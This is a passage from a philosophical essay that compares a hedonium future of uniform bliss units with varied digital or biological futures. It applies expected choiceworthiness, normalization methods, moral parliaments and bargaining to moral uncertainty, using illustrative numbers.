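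A biological future avoids most of this risk. In the PhilPapers survey, 95.2 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned toward the view that some adult humans are conscious, and 0.2 per cent rejected or leaned against it. Some risk would return if engineers altered biological brains beyond recognition. Biological minds would probably also need far more energy than digital ones, so a biological future could contain many fewer lives.

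Some risks affect a varied digital future more than they affect hedonium. If existing people moved into such a future by replacing their brains with digital emulations, they might not survive. In the survey, 54.2 per cent accepted or leaned toward the view that this would be death, and 27.5 per cent accepted or leaned toward survival. Hedonium could work as intended even if nobody survived as a bliss unit. Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that society could treat digital beings as property, or give them votes and, because there would be so many of them, let them decide how everyone lives. Bliss units would not vote, and they have no plans for an owner to frustrate.

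### Armstrong's semantic problem

A designer with the right theory of consciousness would still have to work out which conscious state is pleasure. Armstrong (2015), in *Hedonium's semantic problem*, describes a very simple program that has a variable called "My_happiness" set to the maximum and keeps repeating that it has ultimate happiness. If English speakers swapped the meanings of "happiness" and "suffering", the same message would mean that the program had ultimate suffering, although nothing inside it had changed, so the label can't be what makes the program happy.

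Armstrong agrees with the philosopher John Searle that a system can manipulate symbols by rules without understanding what they mean. Searle's example is a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. Unlike Searle, Armstrong thinks an artificial mind's symbols can have meaning if they correspond closely enough to its surroundings, which may be virtual. A brain that formed by chance and briefly went through the same states as Napoleon's wouldn't meet this condition, because its thoughts wouldn't correspond to anything around it.

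He suggests checking what a system's symbols mean by seeing whether it predicts events well, whether only one sensible interpretation fits the relations between its symbols, and whether its states behave as they should. Nostalgia for childhood, for example, should arise when someone sees a house like their childhood home. Such a connection is better evidence if the programmers did not build it in.

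These checks are hard for a bliss unit to pass. Armstrong argues that if the unit's joy builds on the memory of an earlier happy experience, the unit must actually store and retrieve memories each time it runs. If it only contains a pointer to a memory stored elsewhere, someone could change what the unit's state means by changing that memory, without changing the unit. Expectation raises a similar problem, because expecting something means being open to surprise, and a unit that replays the same moment forever is either always right or always wrong.

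Armstrong concludes that genuine happiness may require agents with rich and varied interactions. He would probably not object to a universe full of such agents at their happiest, but he doubts that "hedonium" is the right word for them. If he is right, the most efficient source of pleasure might look more like a varied future than a uniform one.

The argument is strongest for complex emotions, which involve memories or expectations. Simple pleasures, such as a baby's enjoyment of warmth, may not need symbols, so an account of how thoughts get their meaning may explain little about how feelings arise. Critics can also point to a human brain kept in constant pleasure by direct stimulation, which seems to have real pleasure without a rich life. A computer might reproduce that state. Armstrong asks in reply what remains of such a person if they never use their memories or other faculties. If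 we could remove those faculties without changing anything, perhaps the person has already lost them. This casts doubt on whether the result is still a human being, but it doesn't show that the pleasure has gone.

Even if simple pleasures need no symbols, a designer would still have to find the right physical state and check that it feels good outside a normal brain. We usually identify pleasure from what people say and do. A designer could start with someone who reports bliss and remove one faculty at a time, but the reports would stop once the person lost language. A finished bliss unit might do nothing, so an observer might be unable to tell whether it was in bliss, numb or in agony.

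A hedonist may therefore do better to build minds complex enough to report their feelings. Like adding an attitude to each unit, this is worthwhile if the higher chance of real pleasure makes up for the extra resources.

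## Choosing under uncertainty between theories of value

Someone may have to decide about hedonium before philosophers agree on what is valuable. One proposal is to treat doubt about values like doubt about facts. When a doctor is unsure which disease a patient has, she considers how likely each diagnosis is and how much good or harm each drug would do if that diagnosis were right. Someone unsure which theory of value is true could weigh the theories in the same way.

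### Expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend this proposal. They call the strength of the reasons for choosing an option its choiceworthiness. If a person has credence C(Tᵢ) in theory Tᵢ, and an option A has choiceworthiness CWᵢ(A) according to that theory, then the expected choiceworthiness of A is

C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + … + C(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A).

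The rule is to choose the option for which this average is highest.

The table applies the formula to the uniform and varied futures, using scores from earlier sections. The desire theorist's scores assume that bliss units have no desires. The credences are illustrative, like those used for the premises behind hedonium.

| Theory | Credence | Uniform future | Varied future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 0.2 | 100 | 1 |
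| Desire theory | 0.3 | 0 | 5 |
| Objective-list theory that caps pleasure at 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 20.5 | 4.2 |

The uniform future ranks first by a wide margin, although a person with these credences is 80 per cent confident that the varied future is better. Hedonism contributes 20 of the 20.5 points.

In the calculation, the only reason to create a future is its value. Anyone who also gives some credence to a theory on which taking galaxies without asking is wrong would need to add a row for that theory.

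### Why the theories need a common unit

The sum of 20.5 is meaningful only if a point represents the same amount of value in every row, and nothing in the theories guarantees this. A theory that ranks all gambles determines how its own differences in value compare with each other, but we can multiply all its scores by any positive number without changing the theory. A hedonist who scores the two futures 100 and 1 agrees completely with one who scores them 1 and 0.01. Averaging across theories therefore requires an intertheoretic comparison, a claim about how a difference in value on one theory compares with a difference on another.

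Suppose we give an empty universe a score of 0 on every theory and set each theory's better option to 1. The scores for the uniform and varied futures become 1 and 0.01 for hedonism, 0 and 1 for the desire theory, and 0.2 and 1 for the list theory. The expected values are now

0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.30 for the uniform future, and

0.2 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.802 for the varied future.

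The ranking has reversed, even though the theories and the credences are the same.

The best argument for the first calculation is that some theories seem to share a unit of value. MacAskill and colleagues argue that if two views disagree on only one issue, it is natural to assume that they assign the same importance to everything else. For example, killing an animal seems a much more serious wrong if animals have rights like ours than if they don't. Hedonists and objective-list theorists agree that a first unit of pleasure is good, so we might give it a value of 1 on both theories. It is harder to find anything that desire theorists and hedonists value for the same reason.

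Matching two theories on a point of agreement can also give inconsistent results. Utilitarians count benefits equally, while prioritarians give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Suppose a drug would give Annie nine more years of life, and a prioritarian measures the value of a life by the square root of its length. If Annie is 16, the drug is worth √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian and 9 to the utilitarian. If she is 64, it is worth √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian but still 9 to the utilitarian. If we match the theories by treating the drug as equally valuable under both, one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 17 in the second.

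We face a similar choice with hedonism. We could match it with the list theory on the value of the whole varied future instead of on the first unit of pleasure. The varied future would then score 5 for the hedonist too, and the hedonist's score for the uniform future would rise to 500. The expected values would be 100.5 for the uniform future and 5 for the varied one. Both comparisons seem reasonable, but the second gives hedonism five times as much weight.

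### Adding doubts about consciousness

The formula can also cover uncertainty about facts, as *Making decisions when both morally and empirically uncertain* explains. Suppose there is a 0.9 probability that the minds in the varied future have feelings, and minds without feelings are worth 0 on every theory. The varied future's expected value in the shared unit falls to 0.9 × 4.2 = 3.78. If the probability that the bliss units have feelings is q, the uniform future's expected value is 20.5q, which exceeds 3.78 only if q is above about 0.18.

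The illustrative credence of 0.3 in the designer's theory of consciousness would pass this test, but the uniform future's value also depends on two other claims. Earlier we gave a credence of 0.6 to the claim that pleasure needs no object or separate desire, and 0.6 to the claim that copies add up in full. If we count the uniform future as worthless when any of the three claims is false, its value is 20.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 2.2, so the varied future comes first even on the shared unit.

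If we instead set each theory's better option to 1, hedonium scores lower than the varied future at any value of q. Even if its units certainly have feelings, hedonium scores 0.30, while the varied future scores 0.9 × 0.802, or about 0.72.

The credence in hedonism needed to favour hedonium depends on how the theories' values are scaled. We assume that all the minds have feelings and keep the credences in the other two theories in the ratio of 3 to 5. If h is the credence in hedonism, the uniform future scores 100h + 0.625(1 − h) on the shared unit and the varied future scores h + 5(1 − h), so the uniform future is ahead whenever h is above about 0.04. If each theory's better option is set to 1 instead, h must be above about 0.47. A person who is 10 per cent confident in hedonism should therefore choose hedonium on the first scale and reject it on the second.

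These calculations assume that a failed unit feels nothing. In a note in *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) mentions draft work on how much weight bad things such as suffering should have under moral uncertainty. His own estimate is about 4 to 10 times the weight of good things. On that weighting, if a failed unit could feel pain as intense as the intended pleasure, pleasure would have to be at least 4 to 10 times as likely as pain to justify building the units.

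### Range, variance and pairwise normalization

Normalization puts theories on a common scale. Range normalization, which Ted Lockhart proposed, makes the distance between the best and worst options the same on every theory. We used it when we set each theory's better option to 1, with the empty universe as the worst option. Variance normalization gives every theory the same variance, which is the average squared distance of its options' scores from their mean. To apply it, we subtract the mean from each score and divide by the standard deviation. In pairwise normalization, we take two theories at a time and look for a difference in value on which they agree, as we did with the first unit of pleasure.

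Range and variance normalization depend on which options we include. The table shows the uniform future's expected score minus the varied future's, so a positive number means hedonium ranks higher. Only the signs are comparable between columns. A universe of dolorium scores −100 on all three theories, assuming its inhabitants want their pain to stop and the list theory caps pleasure but not pain.

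| Options included | Shared unit | Range | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform and varied futures | 16.3 | −0.60 | −1.20 |
| The same, and an empty universe | 16.3 | −0.50 | −1.14 |
| The same, and a universe of dolorium | 16.3 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

When there are only two options, both methods make the difference between them the same size under every theory, so the credences alone determine the choice. Adding dolorium stretches the list theory's range from 5 points to 105, so the 4-point difference between the uniform and varied futures becomes a small fraction of the range. Hedonism's range only doubles, from 100 to 200, so its 99-point difference is still about half of the range.

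Oddly, including an option nobody would choose can change which of the other two ranks higher. This violates a principle philosophers call Contraction Consistency. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively accept such violations because the alternative is to measure a theory's spread over every conceivable option, and nobody knows what that spread is. Anyone who uses these methods to judge hedonium should at least check whether changing the list of options changes the result.

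The argument for normalizing theories by variance rather than range is that it gives them equal influence at equal credence. Suppose Sophie has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory with limits on value, where the worst possible act forces 10 billion people to live in agony. Her remaining credence is in an absolutist theory on which every act is either permitted or forbidden. She could save her family by lying to a murderer. Under range normalization, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as 10 billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so Sophie should let her family die. Variance normalization gives the absolutist theory less influence because it places every act at one extreme or the other, which makes its variance very large before rescaling.

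Variance normalization is open to manipulation, because a designer could change every theory's variance by listing a thousand slightly different kinds of bliss as separate options. MacAskill and colleagues answer that each option needs a size, so that dividing one into a thousand parts leaves the total unchanged. This prevents the manipulation, but someone still has to decide how large an option hedonium is compared with the varied future. They also recommend variance normalization only for theories that have no common unit. If hedonism and the list theory share one, normalizing each separately would discard information.

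Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much the choice of method can matter. They compare three utilitarian views that differ in whether value has an upper or lower limit, and give each a credence of one third. Their "common-sense utopia" is a society of a hundred billion free and happy people in our solar system.

| Outcome | No limits | Upper and lower limits | Upper limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
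| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

A cautious plan has a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. An ambitious plan has a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. If we average the table's scores without adjusting them, counting a near-best future as 1 and treating dystopia as the worst feasible future, the cautious plan scores about 0.53 and the ambitious plan about −333.

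Pairwise normalization reverses this. The view without limits and the view with only an upper limit seem to agree about how bad suffering is, so the worst future should score −10,000 on both, which raises the best future to 10,000 on the view without limits. The two views with an upper limit seem to agree about good outcomes, so their scores don't change. The ambitious plan now averages about 1,667 and the cautious one about 167. Under variance normalization, Moorhouse and MacAskill find the plans almost equal, with the cautious one slightly ahead.

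Moorhouse and MacAskill reject methods that compare theories by treating the best or worst feasible future as equally important on each, because the results would depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the part of the universe we can affect is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Under such a method, anyone who learned this should have given a view that sets no limit on value less than a billionth of its previous weight, even in choices whose effects were already known. This is a good objection to setting each theory's better option to 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that on the more plausible methods, views without an upper limit should count for more in choices between good futures. That favours a hedonist over critics who cap the value of a future, but it equally favours an objective-list theorist who thinks each further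 galaxy of varied lives adds as much value as the last.

### When high-stakes theories dominate

On the shared unit, the less confident we are in hedonism, the more pleasure hedonium has to produce to rank first, but there is no limit on how much we can assume it produces. If designers could get 10,000 units of pleasure instead of 100, a credence in hedonism of about 0.0004 would be enough to rank hedonium first. With a million units, about 0.000004 would do. The ranking would then depend far more on an engineering estimate that nobody can check than on philosophers' arguments about well-being.

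Critics call this swamping. Brian Hedden's example compares total utilitarianism with average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average happiness. Suppose a policy would increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. If a unit of total happiness is worth as much as a unit of average happiness, a person should support the policy unless they are more than 99.9999999916 per cent confident in the average view.

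Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord are inclined to accept conclusions of this kind. MacAskill and colleagues reply that such cases show at most that some pairs of theories have no common unit, in which case variance normalization can prevent one theory from swamping the other. This reply helps more with total and average utilitarianism than with hedonism and a list theory that includes pleasure, because the case for a common unit is stronger for the second pair.

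Theories that oppose hedonism can also dominate the choice because of the stakes they assign. Hooker suggests that no amount of passive pleasure can match knowledge or friendship. On a scale where pleasure keeps its ordinary value, this gives the varied future an infinite advantage, so even a one-in-a-million credence in his suggestion would outweigh all the hedonist's pleasure. Anyone who relies on large stakes to support hedonium therefore needs a reason to exclude infinite stakes against it.

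Philosophers call this the problem of fanaticism. In MacAskill and colleagues' example, Doug can save ten people by telling a lie. He has 99 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in an absolutist theory on which lying is infinitely wrong, so the expected choiceworthiness of lying is minus infinity. Jacob Ross suggests either accepting this result or giving such theories no more than an infinitesimal credence. But a credence of 0 would mean that no evidence could change Doug's mind. Accepting the result doesn't work either, because Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. Every option then has some chance of being infinitely bad, and the formula can't be used to choose between them.

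Their main reply is that infinite stakes also cause this problem under uncertainty about facts. Someone who gives any credence to an infinitely good heaven faces Doug's problem even without moral uncertainty, and no solution is wholly satisfactory. The reply shows that the problem isn't unique to moral uncertainty, but it doesn't make the formula safer to use for decisions about galaxies.

They also suggest that Doug could divide his credence between two ways of comparing the theories. Utilitarianism and absolutism might agree on how good it is to save a life, which makes lying infinitely worse than letting people die. The theories might instead agree on how bad it is to lie, which makes saving a life infinitely more important on the utilitarian view. If Doug gives the second comparison even a little credence, the stakes are infinite on both sides and he may lie. Dividing credence between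 scales in this way would not settle the question of hedonium. If we averaged the shared-unit scores with the scores that set each better option to 1, the larger numbers would dominate the average, and we would need another scale to prevent that.

### Methods that need fewer comparisons

The simplest alternative is to act on the theory one finds most likely. In the example this is the list theory, which favours the varied future. But the result depends on how we divide the theories. Suppose we split the list theory into three versions that cap pleasure at 1, 2 and 3 units, with a credence of about 0.17 each, and the desire theory into versions about actual and informed desires, with 0.15 each. Hedonism is now the most likely theory, with a credence of 0.2, so the method recommends hedonium, even though the person is still 80 per cent confident that the varied future is better.

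Choosing the option most likely to be best avoids this problem, because the varied future still has 80 per cent of the credence behind it. MacAskill and Ord criticize both methods in *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?* (2020), and propose considering how much is at stake as well as how likely each theory is. The usual example is a doctor with three drugs, whose patient has one of two equally likely diseases. Each of the first two drugs cures one disease but kills a patient who has the other. The third almost cures either disease. The doctor should choose the third drug, although it is certainly not the best one. Similarly, a compromise such as the reserve future might be second best on every theory and still be the wisest choice.

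Toby Newberry and Toby Ord propose an imaginary moral parliament. Delegates represent each theory in proportion to one's credence in it, and they debate, make deals and vote. A parliament of 100 would have 20 hedonists, 30 desire theorists and 50 list theorists. Under majority voting, the hedonists would lose by 80 votes to 20 and have nothing to offer in a deal. Newberry and Ord prefer a rule under which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. The hedonists would then have a 20 per cent chance of getting hedonium everywhere, and they could trade that chance for a guaranteed share of the galaxies.

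Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt instead treat the decision as bargaining between parts of one person, each committed to a different theory. One standard solution multiplies each side's gain over what it would get without an agreement, after raising the gain to the power of the credence in that theory. Suppose the bargainers can give a share s of the galaxies to bliss units and the rest to varied lives, and an empty universe follows if they fail to agree. The solution is the share that maximizes

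(1 + 99s)^0.2 × (5 − 5s)^0.3 × (5 − 4s)^0.5,

which is about 22 per cent. If we multiplied all the hedonist's scores by a million, the whole product would increase by the same factor and the best share would stay the same. Bargaining therefore needs no common unit, and a high-stakes theory cannot take everything.

Bargaining needs an assumption about what happens without an agreement. If a lottery would then choose one theory to decide everything, with chances equal to the credences, the best share to give the hedonist would be exactly 20 per cent. A larger share would give the other two sides less than they could expect from the lottery, and a smaller share would give the hedonist less.

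Unlike people, theories have no interests, and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli points out that we can't treat them unfairly. A doctor with a credence of 0.2 in a diagnosis doesn't owe it a fifth of the treatment. Fairness is a good reason to give a hedonist neighbour some galaxies, but a person deciding alone needs a different reason to give some to hedonism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that maximizing expected choiceworthiness is better than their own bargaining approach.

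### One use of all resources or several

Expected choiceworthiness usually favours putting everything into one use if value is proportional to resources. With a share s of the galaxies for bliss units, the expected value on the shared unit is

20.5s + 4.2(1 − s) = 4.2 + 16.3s.

Each galaxy devoted to hedonium adds the same amount of expected value, so the best share of galaxies to devote to it is 100 per cent. On the scale that sets each theory's better option to 1, each such galaxy instead subtracts the same amount, so the best share is 0. Uncertainty about the theories affects which use gets all the galaxies, but it doesn't lead to dividing them between uses.

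Diminishing returns can favour dividing the galaxies between the two uses. If, for illustration, each use contributes in proportion to the square root of its share, the expected value is 20.5√s + 4.2√(1 − s), which is highest when bliss units get about 96 per cent of the galaxies. On the other scale, their best share is about 12 per cent. The scale still matters a great deal, but both uses get some galaxies in either case, because the first galaxies given to a use add much more value than the last.

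Perhaps few theories have diminishing returns at this scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if value has an upper limit, the natural limit is on the value of the whole universe. The universe probably contains a vast number of other civilizations that we will never affect, so anything we do changes the total only slightly, and over such a small range value rises almost in proportion to what we add. To have diminishing returns, a theory must therefore apply the limit only to the difference that our own civilization makes, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think such views have serious problems.

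The theories could also differ in how much they value additional galaxies, which would make the reserve future more attractive. Suppose a hedonist values every galaxy equally, but one galaxy of varied lives gives desire and list theorists 90 per cent of what they want. The reserve future then scores almost 100 on hedonism and 4.5 on each of the other theories.

| Future | Shared unit | Each theory's better option set to 1 |
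|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 20.5 | 0.30 |
| Varied | 4.2 | 0.80 |
| Reserve, if one galaxy is nearly enough | 23.6 | 0.92 |
| Reserve, if value is proportional to resources | 20.5 | 0.30 |

If one galaxy of varied lives is nearly enough under the non-hedonist theories, the reserve future ranks first on both scales, and a person could choose it without deciding how to compare the theories. If each such galaxy adds the same value, the reserve future is worth about the same as the uniform one. The choice can therefore depend more on how much value a second galaxy adds under the non-hedonist theories than on the credence in hedonism. That added value also determines whether actual people with different values could gain by trading galaxies.

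### Whether moral uncertainty should guide action at all

Some philosophers think that what a person ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, not on how likely the person thinks each theory is. On this view, if hedonism is false, someone who gives it a 20% chance of being true has no more reason to build hedonium than someone who has never heard of hedonism.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson supports this view with the case of Bob, who could visit an art gallery on his way home. Bob knows that the art is beautiful but that he won't enjoy it. He thinks it is possible, though unlikely, that appreciating beauty is good for him in itself. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake by walking straight home. He also thinks that if uncertainty about what is good for us doesn't affect what we should do, moral uncertainty doesn't either.

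MacAskill and colleagues reply that Bob could spend the time on something he enjoys, so he would give up that enjoyment by visiting. But if two routes home were equally long and pleasant, they think he should take the one that passes great architecture. They also imagine Charlie, who is fairly confident in hedonism. An experience machine would make his life slightly more pleasant but deprive him of real friendship and achievement. Entering seems too risky for him, even if hedonism turns out to be true.

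These cases support taking moral uncertainty into account when one option requires little or no sacrifice. They give much less support to converting galaxies into hedonium because of a 4 per cent credence in hedonism. Charlie's case even suggests caution about hedonium, since he gives up a little pleasure to protect goods he thinks are probably worthless.

A stronger reply is that people often cannot tell whether their doubt is moral or factual. Sophie, in another example from *Moral Uncertainty*, thinks it wrong to eat any animal that is a person, but is unsure whether chickens are persons. She does not know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. It would be strange if her decision depended on which it was. Someone who doubts that a bliss unit has pleasure may likewise not know whether they are unsure how the unit works or what pleasure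 is.

Someone can accept this reply without choosing by the plain average. MacAskill and colleagues would allow risk aversion here if it is rational when facts are uncertain. On the shared unit, the uniform future has an 80 per cent chance of scoring 1 or less, while the varied future has an 80 per cent chance of scoring 5. A sufficiently cautious person could prefer the varied future despite its lower average.

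Moral uncertainty also gives people a reason to learn more before they act. Suppose further study would reveal which of the three theories is true. People would then build the uniform future if hedonism were true and the varied future otherwise. The expected value of this plan is 0.2 × 100 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 24 on the shared unit, compared with 20.5 for the best choice without study. If each theory's better option is instead set to 1, the expected values are 1 and 0.802. If value is proportional to resources, waiting for the answer is worthwhile on both scales as long as it wastes less than about 15 per cent of them. Real study would probably leave some doubt, so it would justify a shorter wait.
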